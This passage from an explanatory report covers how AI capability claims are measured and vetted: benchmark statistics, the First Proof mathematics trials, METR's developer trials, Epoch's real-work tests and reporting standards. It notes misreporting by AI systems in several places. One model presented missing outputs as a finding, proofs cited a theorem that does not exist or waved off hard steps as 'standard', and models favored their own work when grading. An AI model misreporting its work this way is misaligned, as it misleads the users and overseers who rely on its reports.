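| Average single try | 50% | 50% |
| At least one success in five tries | 50% | 97% |
| Success on all five tries | 50% | 3% |

Researchers call the second measure pass@5 and the third pass^5. If a model solves a task with probability p, its chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and its chance of succeeding every time is pᵏ. Testers calculate both chances for each task and then average them across tasks. They can't put the average score into the formulas, because that would treat model A as if it were model B.

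A best-of-k score is useful to someone who can check the answers, but comparing it with another model's single-try score is misleading. Bjarnason and colleagues' agent scored 18.5 points higher with five tries than with one.

Real agents are often more like model B than their averages suggest. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of planning and optimization problems, one agent attempted 107 tasks three times each. It solved 47 at least once but only 14 all three times. An agent's overall score can also stay steady while its results on individual cases vary. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of another agent on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16, yet the standard deviation of its overall score was only 0.94 on a 100-point scale.

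NIST's draft guidelines on benchmark tests treated the number of tries per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and precision. The main point of Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which a group of its researchers sent in March, is that repeated runs also measure consistency, a separate property that a score can't reveal. If an agent fails the same tasks every time, its users can learn to avoid those tasks or have a person do them, but they can't do this if it fails different tasks each time. The researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and used five per task in their own study.

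That study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), gives each task a consistency score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, consistency was modest at best, and the newest models were not reliably better on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

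Consistency scores can also mislead. A model that fails every task every time gets a perfect 1, so the score means little without the success rate. Using only five runs also overstates an erratic model's consistency, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure. Model B would average 0.2 instead of 0. One of the two benchmarks had only 26 usable tasks, because 24 of the original 50 contained errors. The results are therefore weak evidence about which model is the most consistent, though they are good evidence that inconsistency is common.

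### These questions, or questions like them

A score of 80% can mean that the model gets 80% of this benchmark right, or that it would get about 80% right on the wider class of questions that the benchmark represents. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy" in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which NIST published in February as AI 800-3.

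Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different margins of error. A benchmark's questions are fixed, so benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because the model's answers can vary, and enough repeated runs can make that uncertainty as small as a tester wants. An estimate of generalized accuracy also depends on which questions happened to be in the benchmark. The margin given by √(p(1 − p)/n) is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

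Benchmark accuracy is the right measure when the benchmark's particular questions are the ones that matter. Wang gives the examples of a driving theory test with published questions and of famous open problems, where nobody would object to a sample of one. For most claims about ability, people want generalized accuracy.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). They analyzed the results with generalized linear mixed models, a kind of regression long used in other fields. The regression estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together, and treats the questions as a sample from a larger population.

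According to NIST's summary of the findings, *New Report*, this method gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from a simple average, but with narrower intervals. On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer could be sure that one model did better on those questions and still not know which would do better on new ones.

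The method also showed that chemistry questions were especially hard for the models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how well the models did. A set of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. Their results were steadier on each table question than on each logic question, but varied more between table questions than between logic questions. The logic results were closer to the pattern of model B.

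Mixed models need more assumptions than a simple average, though testers can check some of them. One is that the questions are a fair sample of the wider class, which no formula can guarantee. Bean and colleagues found that most benchmark makers don't draw their questions at random. Generalized accuracy then describes a hypothetical population of questions similar to those in the benchmark, and whether that population resembles real work is a question of validity rather than statistics.

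### What finite tests can certify

Any test covers a finite number of cases, while a claim such as "the model can add" covers infinitely many. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) works out mathematically when a finite test can support such a claim. The answer depends on whether the claim is about average performance or about a rule that the model always follows.

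Averages are the easier case, because the same trials can be used for several settings. Suppose a model will add numbers in a shop, where 90% of the sums are short, and in a laboratory, where only 20% are. A tester can draw one pool of sums, half short and half long, and weight the results by how common each kind of sum is in each place. If the model gets 1% of the short sums and 10% of the long ones wrong, its error rate will be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9% in the shop and 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2% in the laboratory.

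This works because the two places use the same kinds of sum in different proportions. Wu and colleagues prove that for m settings, a shared pool needs a number of questions roughly proportional to

(1 + V) × log(m/δ)/ε²

Here ε is the error the tester will accept, and δ is the chance of exceeding it. V measures how poorly the best shared pool matches the setting it fits worst. When the settings overlap well, V is small, and adding more settings requires few extra questions because m appears only inside a logarithm. If the settings have nothing in common, the tester has to test each one separately, so the number of questions grows in proportion to m.

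The guarantee holds whatever goes on inside the model, even if its answers are random. But it assumes that the model stays the same during testing and that the tester can ask questions typical of each setting. A company that doesn't know what its customers will ask can't meet the second condition.

Rules are much harder to certify. Wu and colleagues compare a system that is always right with one that is wrong only on a single block of consecutive inputs in an unknown place. The two give the same answers until the tester asks about an input inside the block, so earlier answers don't help the tester choose the next question. The flawed system can be simple, since it only has to check whether an input lies between two numbers.

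There are about eight quadrillion pairs of eight-digit numbers. A model that added all of them correctly except for a hidden block of a billion would get a perfect score on a test of a million random sums about 88% of the time. That score would be excellent evidence for the true claim that the model gets fewer than three in a million such sums wrong, but it would not show that the model always adds correctly.

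The theorem covers tests that use only a system's answers. It applies to Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks but have not proved them. The theorem also allows exceptions when testers know enough about the kind of system they have. For example, they might know that it computes a parity function, which reports whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so 20 random questions will almost certainly reveal whether the system computes the wrong one.

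Nobody has that kind of knowledge about how a language model adds. The theorem implies only that passing tests can't rule out hidden blocks of errors, not that such blocks are likely. A model's mistakes in arithmetic usually follow a pattern that testers can look for, such as getting more common as numbers get longer. A guarantee for every sum would have to come from something other than testing, such as having the model call a calculator program that someone has proved correct.

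Whether tests can support the claim "the model can add" therefore depends on what the claim means. If it means that the model has added two numbers at least once, one genuine success is enough. If it means that the model adds reliably, 300 correct answers out of 300 support a statement such as "given two random eight-digit numbers in this prompt, without tools, it returns the exact sum at least 99% of the time". If it means that the model will never make a mistake, no number of correct answers is enough.

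## Trials with new problems and real work

A benchmark needs hundreds of questions, so the questions have to be easy to mark. This leaves out much of what people most want to know, such as whether a model can prove a new theorem or save a programmer time. Some researchers therefore run trials with far fewer tasks. They use problems whose solutions nobody has published, or jobs that someone needs done, and judge the results by the standards of the people who do that work.

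### First Proof's informal start

On February 5, 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten problems from their own research in a project called First Proof. They had already solved all ten but had released the proofs only in encrypted form, so that no model could have trained on them. Anyone could try the problems with any AI system until the mathematicians revealed the solutions nine days later.

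Even so, some of the problems were not new to the models. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that an archived copy of one organizer's website contained a sketch of his proof, and that a proof almost identical to that of another problem already existed. When the organizers tested AI models on the ten problems, the models produced confident proofs of all of them. Only two were correct, including the one for the problem with the existing proof, but the models failed the problem with the archived sketch.

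OpenAI spent the week using an unreleased model to work on the problems. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six of its ten solutions "have a high chance of being correct", though mathematicians soon pointed to possible gaps in at least one.

It was also unclear how much the model had done alone. First Proof's rules banned mathematical help from people, but OpenAI had used "expert feedback" from mathematicians. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes the company's explanation that its staff "sometimes suggested retrying strategies that appeared fruitful in earlier attempts". Even a small hint like this can matter, because choosing the right strategy can be much of the work in a proof. OpenAI's records of the hints and attempts were incomplete, so its count of six was at best a joint result of people and models.

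### The same idea with controls

The organizers set up a foundation and spent March to June on a second batch of problems. In this round they ran every system themselves, on rented servers. Each system received the ten problems in one file and had 24 hours to return its proofs, with no human help. On June 10, the organizers published the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports, the logs and the code.

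*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how thirty mathematicians, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days to mark the proofs. They did not know which system had written which proof, because the organizers had replaced the systems' names with animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger. Two or three referees read each solution and rated it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. The organizers then settled on one verdict for each solution and counted the top two ratings as passes.

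Whether a proof passed depended on whether it needed minor or major revisions, so the referees had a rule for telling them apart. A revision was minor if they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the error without anyone checking the correction. A correct proof could not fail because of bad writing or missing citations.

Three of the four systems were harnesses from university teams, and the fourth was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt for each problem:

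| System | Main model | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | 9 | about $1,014 |

ProofCouncil has only nine results because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors on one problem until the harness ran out of time. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which uses the same main model, solved that problem. Abouzaid and colleagues therefore find it plausible that ProofCouncil would have solved it too.

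For seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems gave a correct proof. A mathematician who used only one system would have got at most six correct proofs, and she would have had to work out which ones were correct.

UCLA's harness passed the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro but cost 41 times as much. ProofCouncil passed two problems that ChatGPT failed, so its extra spending may have helped. However, it spent the most, $951, on a problem in metric geometry, and the referees rejected that proof.

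### What the referees and authors added

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to that geometry problem shows why experts were needed to mark the answers. It attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, and deduced the result from it in a few steps. The theorem was essentially the statement ChatGPT had to prove, and Guth's paper contains no such theorem. On another problem, ChatGPT cited a real result but stated it as holding everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere. The referees thought a non-expert would struggle to find this error.

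According to Abouzaid and colleagues, such errors followed a pattern in which the AI systems often proved the routine steps in great detail but skipped the hardest one, sometimes by calling it a "standard" argument. A reader who judged the proofs by their general care and polish would therefore have accepted too many of them.

Before the test, the people who wrote each problem also recorded how hard it was and what a solution would require. Richard Schwartz adapted his problem from a theorem he had recently published about paper Möbius bands. He predicted that a system would have to either find its own proof or recognize that his paper was relevant and translate its argument. He wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct proof that did not resemble his.

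Three systems solved Schwartz's problem, all by translating his argument. None credited him properly, and two did not cite the paper at all. Schwartz had described this approach beforehand, so nobody could later present the proofs as independent discoveries. He had also changed the problem so that his published results did not apply directly, which prevented anyone from dismissing the proofs as copying.

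The authors' statements also make it possible to compare what is hard for people with what is hard for AI:

| Problem | Time the authors needed | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial topology | 3–4 hours | All four |
| Metric geometry | About two weeks, at a third of working time | None |
| Stochastic equations | 4–5 weeks | ProofCouncil |
| Lattice theory | 4–5 months | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and UCLA |

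ChatGPT solved the lattice problem for $11. ProofCouncil's proof for the stochastic equations used a different approach from the human proof and also established a stronger result. A human estimate of difficulty therefore did not reliably predict which problems the systems would solve, at least beyond the easiest one.

Nature describes the June trial as the first to combine research-level questions, problems absent from training data and formal grading by mathematicians. A program can mark most of FrontierMath's numerical answers, but First Proof needed 30 specialists to mark 39 proofs.

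### What ten problems can and can't show

The June results were strong evidence that public AI systems could prove some research-level statements unaided, but weak evidence about how often, because a score of six out of ten has a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 83% (Wilson's formula). They could not establish that ProofCouncil was better than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, because the two systems differed on only three problems and one of those differences came from the server errors.

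That interval also assumes that the ten problems were a random sample of some larger class, which they were not. The organizers asked for problems that needed an unusual idea and had a proof of at most eight pages, and they chose a balance of fields. A mathematician's typical problem may need a much longer proof, or the statement to be proved may turn out to be false. Anyone attempting a First Proof problem knew that someone had already solved it.

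The authors had also screened the problems in April by giving them to several models with a 30-minute limit. None of the models solved any of the final ten. The organizers discarded two candidates, one because a model immediately reduced it to a known result and the other because a model found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. Such screening lowers scores, though probably not by much here. If both candidates had been kept and ProofCouncil had solved them, it would have passed eight of 12, or 67%, instead of 60%.

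Screening may have affected the comparison between systems more. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind Princeton's harness, was among the models used for screening, so it had already failed all ten of the final problems. GPT-5.5 Pro was not used for screening because the organizers could not use it without OpenAI retaining the problems. Princeton's team also reported that timeouts had corrupted at least four of its calls. The single pass is poor evidence of what Gemini could do in better conditions.

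First Proof tested only public models, and The FAS Current, a Harvard publication, reports that the organizers turned down offers to test companies' internal ones. This kept the trial relevant to mathematicians, who can't use unreleased models, but it also meant that the trial didn't measure what the best existing AI systems could do. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the companies' internal efforts had vastly outperformed their public models in February.

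The foundation accepted donations from OpenAI, whose model it tested, and from Anthropic, which did not enter in June. It did not use the money to pay its board or the editors who decided the verdicts. The problems' authors agreed not to work for AI companies from March to September. Blind marking protected the verdicts from favoritism, but it did not protect earlier decisions, such as the choice of problems. Outsiders can read every proof and report, so they can challenge a verdict they think is biased.

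### The third batch

First Proof tested five systems on ten new problems in early October. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages. Referees now gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work, and a wrong answer could earn a negative score. A system could therefore score higher by leaving a problem blank than by submitting a wrong answer. This suits users, who may lose days to a false proof but not to a blank answer.

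First Proof (2026) announced the results on October 14:

| System | Correct | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, now using mainly GPT-6 Astra models | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 7 of 10 | $36 |
| Humanize, using Kimi K3 | 0 of 10 | about $2,000 |

The other two systems were MerLean, from an academic team, and Anthropic's Siege, which left some problems blank. For every problem, at least one of the five systems gave a correct solution.

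OpenAI's model passed five problems in June and got seven right in October, which is weak evidence of progress. A system that solves 60% of such problems will get five or fewer out of ten about 37% of the time, and seven or more about 38% of the time. The problems and the marking scheme also changed. The fall in cost, from $117 to $36, is easier to interpret because it does not depend on a few marking decisions.

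First Proof also says that ProofCouncil solved two more problems than in June. According to the published June verdicts, six of ProofCouncil's solutions passed, which would make the increase three.

The gap between GPT-6 Astra and Humanize is too large to put down to luck. GPT-6 Astra won all seven problems on which they differed, and two equally good systems would split seven disagreements that unevenly less than 2% of the time. First Proof also concluded that "open-weight systems", which anyone can download, "are far behind", but its evidence is one such model, Kimi K3, in one harness. A different harness might have done better with Kimi K3, as ProofCouncil did with OpenAI's models. First Proof plans to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027 to find out how they fail.

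The same model can perform very differently on problems that nobody has solved. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI models 68 open Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 for each problem and no human guidance. A solution counted only if it was a Lean proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

This design needs no referees and counts every failure. But it can cost up to $20,400 per model in computing, far more than First Proof. Adamczewski and Bloom also acknowledge that it can't determine how much of a solution came from earlier papers.

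GPT-6 Astra's scores of 70% and 3% are compatible because the two tests used different kinds of problems. First Proof's problems had short proofs that mathematicians had already found, while Bloom chose the Erdős problems from 652 open ones partly for their difficulty. Which score better indicates how well the model "does research mathematics" depends on which set of problems is closer to the research in question.

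### Timing programmers

First Proof can show whether an AI system produces a correct proof, but not whether access to the system makes mathematicians more productive. To measure that, researchers have to compare people who have the tool with people who don't. The comparison is fair only if researchers assign access at random, since people who choose to use AI may differ in skill or have easier work.

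METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran such a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do on their own projects, mostly an hour or two each. METR then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% interval: 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

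This result describes experienced people working on software they knew well with the tools of early 2025, before many developers used coding agents. It can't support a claim that AI slows programmers down in late 2026. The mismatch between belief and measurement still matters, because it means users can be wrong even about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down. A company that asks its programmers how much time AI saves them may get a confident answer that is very wrong.

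A timed trial also counts the time a developer spends writing prompts, waiting, and checking and repairing the model's output. Coding benchmarks leave this time out because they measure whether the model's code passes a set of tests. A model could therefore write correct code for most of a developer's tasks and still save her no time.

### Why the follow-up was harder

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. METR (2026) reported the results in February:

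| Trial | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. METR considers the figures unreliable and thinks the true savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

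Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which would take her ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it would cut her total from 100 hours to 75. If she submits only the five tasks where AI makes no difference, the trial will find no saving. Random assignment can't correct for this, because it makes the comparison fair only for the tasks in the trial.

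Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slowest, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was. Tasks had also become difficult to time, because developers often did something else while an agent worked.

METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the selection bias worse. At the original rate, 246 tasks of one to two hours each would cost about $37,000 to $74,000 in pay alone, and the trial still had a wide confidence interval.

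*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, estimated how much selection might have affected the results. It adjusted for missing tasks and developers, using values that deliberately favored a large benefit, and found a speedup of about 20%. This figure shows how far the estimate moves under generous assumptions, but the author did not offer it as a best guess.

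Surveys are cheaper than trials and give much higher figures. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which would cut the time for a task by two thirds. The survey covered different people and newer tools, so part of the difference from the trial may be real. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work. METR suggests that they had in mind the earlier gap between perceived and actual productivity.

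AI tools probably saved experienced developers time by late 2025, but METR's trial cannot show how much. Trials of this kind also become harder to run as tools improve, because the people who benefit most are the least willing to work without them.

METR is considering several other designs. It could run shorter trials with better pay. It could give all developers the same tasks, which would prevent them from withholding any but make the work less like their own. It could also assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none. This would reduce selective reporting of tasks, but even fewer people might agree to take part, and the trial would need more of them to detect the same effect.

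### Work that someone needs done

Epoch AI tested models on its own work, which ranges from designing graphics to planning research. It marked the output against a rubric listing the requirements it would expect an employee to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in the October version of the test, Epoch tried six models on 11 tasks.

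The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this does not mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job. The models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it.

GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. This error would have been hard to find with an automatic test because the code had run and the report contained a result. Someone who understood the experiment had to notice that the conclusion was wrong.

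Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

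The 17-point difference is a good reason not to choose between models on the index alone. A combined index can hide models' different strengths, and most benchmarks leave out skills that Epoch needs, such as picking out the main finding from a set of results. In the November test, models struggled with that skill. They also tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

The gap is weaker evidence that Fable 5.2 is better at office work in general. With 11 tasks, a model that improves from 20% to 90% on one of them raises its average by more than six points. All the tasks come from one research group with its own standards and house style. In October, Fable 5.1 lost marks for a cluttered chart where Epoch's designer had made a simple one. A bank or a hospital might judge work by different standards.

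Marking by hand takes much longer than running a standard benchmark, but Epoch could not safely have left the marking to the models, because Hong found that they preferred their own output to better work by people. A company that wants to know whether a model can do the company's work would learn more by copying Epoch's method than by relying on Epoch's scores. It would need a few typical tasks, a written standard, and employees with time to mark the results.

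The claim that no model met the standard on any task also depends on which tasks are in the test. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Marcus and Davis did something similar with their GPT-3 questions, but Epoch kept a record of what it had removed and why. With the chart task included, Epoch would have reported that the best model could do one of the 12 tasks most of the time and none of the others to the standard of an employee.

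## Company reports, preprints and peer review

Most people who read a capability claim can't repeat the test behind it. They rely on someone else having checked it, and who that is depends on where the claim appeared:

| Where the claim appears | Who checks it before release | What they look for | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company report | The company's staff, sometimes with outside testers | Whatever the company decides | Days or weeks |
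| Preprint | The authors, then the server's moderators | Whether it is a scholarly paper in the right subject | A few days |
| Conference paper | Usually three or four researchers | Soundness, novelty and clarity | About four months |
| Journal article | Usually two or more researchers and an editor | The same, often over several rounds | Six months or more |

Moderators and reviewers almost never rerun the tests. Reviewers read the paper, question its authors and judge their replies, usually without pay. The closest checking often happens after publication, if other researchers can get the model, the questions and the answers.

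### Company reports

Companies often call the technical report on a new model a model report or system card. A company's staff know its model better than anyone. They can test it before release and without its safety filters, and only they can search all its training data for the test questions. But they also have an interest in good results, and they choose which results to publish.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) describes some of the resulting problems. Companies have compared new models with competitors' outdated scores, and have claimed results "above human average" without specifying which people they meant. They have also altered published tests. For its report on the model o3, OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, a benchmark about laboratory procedures, with open-ended ones. This made the test harder and more realistic, but nobody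 could compare the new scores with earlier ones, and outsiders would need a full description of the changes to repeat the test.

STREAM is a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues developed with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. It covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, though most of its items would suit other subjects. It has six parts:

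| Part | What a company should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance | The danger in question, a sample question and answer, and the results that would show that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability |
| Test and scoring | The number and type of questions, who or what marked the answers, and how well the markers agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and the prompts and tools |
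| Model's results | Average or best scores, the number of runs, the margin of error, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Which people took the test and how, or why no people did |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have disproved it, predictions for the near future, the time staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements |

These details matter most for claims that a model cannot do something. Companies often run such tests to support the claim that a model would not be much help to someone building a weapon. A model that refuses to answer will score close to zero even if it could have answered correctly, so readers need to know whether its safeguards were on during the test.

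Few scientific papers include everything in the last row of the table. Suppose a company says before testing that a score below 40% would rule out a dangerous ability, and the model then scores 60%. The company can't easily claim afterwards that 60% is reassuring too. It is also useful to know how much time passed between the results and the release, because a team with two days to study its results will miss things that a team with two months would find.

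Publishing some details of the tests could help the people the tests are meant to guard against. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that companies instead show these details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report.

STREAM grades how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A company could get full marks for clearly describing 20 questions that any chemistry student could answer. Readers could at least see that the test was poor, which they often can't now.

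Missing details are common in reports on ordinary abilities too. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers about how people report AI tests, designed a short summary sheet and tried to fill it in for existing models. For Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, they had to write "N.A" under the scoring measure for six of 11 benchmark results and had no safety results to enter.

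### Outside checks on Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Citing a large improvement in its hacking ability, the company limited access to selected organizations, which could use the model to secure their own software. Calling a product too dangerous to release also advertises it, so people had good reason to ask for evidence, but few could test the model themselves.

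Anthropic disclosed a lot by the standards of the industry. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, list a technical report, an updated risk assessment and separate evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and CETaS, a British security research center. But Anthropic had redacted important parts of the risk assessment, and the capability tests relied largely on its own methods. Vishwarupe and colleagues chose this example because it was the most cooperative kind of disclosure they could find, and outsiders still could not reproduce the claims that mattered for safety.

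Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in June 2026, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, to about seven months ahead of the trend. It could not tell how much the model improved in practice on earlier methods of finding flaws.

Claims that a model can find software flaws need different evidence from claims that it can exploit them. An exploit either breaks into the target or it doesn't, so testers can give several models the same flaws and count the successes. A long list of newly found flaws is harder to interpret, because even a genuine list may not show how much better the new model is. Readers would also need to know how many flaws an older model would have found in the same code for the same money, how many reports were false alarms, and how many of the flaws an attacker could use.

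The claim that Mythos was a leap in hacking therefore combined at least two claims, and by June outsiders had good evidence for one of them. News reports that treated the whole claim as either proven or hype were wrong.

### Preprints

Moderators of a preprint server such as arXiv check that a submission looks like research and belongs in the right category, but not whether it is correct. Readers have to check that themselves, and they can do it very quickly when a paper is prominent and its materials are public, as two preprints from MIT show.

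*Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* appeared in June 2023. Its authors collected 4,550 questions from the courses MIT students take for degrees in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. They reported that GPT-4, with the right prompts, solved every question in a test set that excluded questions with images.

Within days, three MIT students, Raunak Chowdhuri, Neil Deshmukh and David Koplow, published a reply called *No, GPT4 can't ace MIT*. They had looked through the paper's test questions and code, which were online. About 4% of the questions lacked information needed to answer them, so a perfect score should have been impossible. Some prompts included worked examples that were nearly identical to the question, with the answers. GPT-4 also marked its own work against the official solutions, and the software kept trying new prompts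 until GPT-4 marked an answer as correct.

Three of the paper's authors, all MIT professors, then said that a colleague had posted it without the consent of many of their co-authors. The paper was withdrawn before the end of the month. The only problem mentioned in the withdrawal notice was a lack of permission to release the data, so readers of the notice alone would not have learned that the result was wrong.

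The other preprint took much longer to discredit. In late 2024 a doctoral student in economics at MIT posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a large American company that gave 1,018 materials scientists an AI tool at randomly chosen times. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Leading economists praised the study and newspapers covered it.

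In January 2025 a computer scientist who knew about materials research took his doubts to two MIT economists who had praised the paper. MIT investigated and announced in May that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked arXiv to withdraw the preprint. MIT cited privacy rules and did not publish its findings, so outsiders still don't know exactly what was wrong.

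Many readers found the first paper's claim hard to believe, but anyone could check its files. The second paper reported plausible results from an unnamed company, and nobody outside could examine the data. Ordinary peer review might not have helped with the second paper. The author had submitted it to a leading economics journal, but its referees would have seen much the same text and tables as everyone else.

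A preprint that nobody has criticized may still contain errors. Few preprints get as much attention as these two did, and most errors in the rest probably go unnoticed. OpenAI withdrew three of its mathematics manuscripts a day after posting them, but hundreds of mathematicians were looking at that release.

The number of preprints is also growing faster than the number of people able to read them carefully. Monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. On October 1 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. In its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv called the limit a stopgap in response to AI and complained of more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*. The rise is not very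 surprising, because most researchers never submitted more than two papers a month. The limit can prevent one person from submitting many papers, but it adds no check on the papers that are still submitted.

### DeepSeek-R1 in Nature

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1 and a preprint about it in January 2025. It also published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, so that anyone could run the model. *DeepSeek sets example for AI firms to have work peer reviewed* (2025) reports that DeepSeek submitted the paper to Nature on February 14 and that eight reviewers examined it over several rounds. Nature published it on September 17, about seven months after submission.

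According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review. By the time the reviewed paper came out, people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times.

The paper's main claim was that a model can get better at reasoning by being rewarded for correct final answers, without seeing examples of human reasoning. DeepSeek trained an early version, R1-Zero, this way. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on the AIME mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The January preprint gave the final score as 71.0%. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the two final scores differ by about two problems, and either supports the claim.

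Reviewers asked for less humanlike descriptions of the model and more technical detail, including what kinds of data DeepSeek had trained it on and how safe it was. The published version has a long safety report in its supplement, along with results on fresh test sets. It also reports for the first time that R1 cost $294,000 to train, on top of about $6 million for the model it was built from.

Some of the humanlike language remained. One table shows R1-Zero's working interrupted by "Wait, wait", and Guo and colleagues comment that this let them "witness the power and beauty" of the training method.

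The safety report gave readers useful information. Guo and colleagues rate the model's safety as moderate on its own, about the same as GPT-4o's, and higher when it runs with DeepSeek's risk control system. The lower rating applies to anyone who runs the downloaded weights without that system. They also acknowledge that further training can weaken a public model's protections.

Reviewers were less able to establish where R1's ability came from. In January, the press had reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models, though the web pages used to train its base model would have included some AI-written text. It released only samples of its training data.

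Lewis Tunstall, one of the reviewers and an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, told Nature's reporter that he couldn't be completely sure DeepSeek's account was true. He found it credible mainly because other laboratories had tried the same recipe and got results good enough to make copying unnecessary. They could have done this from the preprint.

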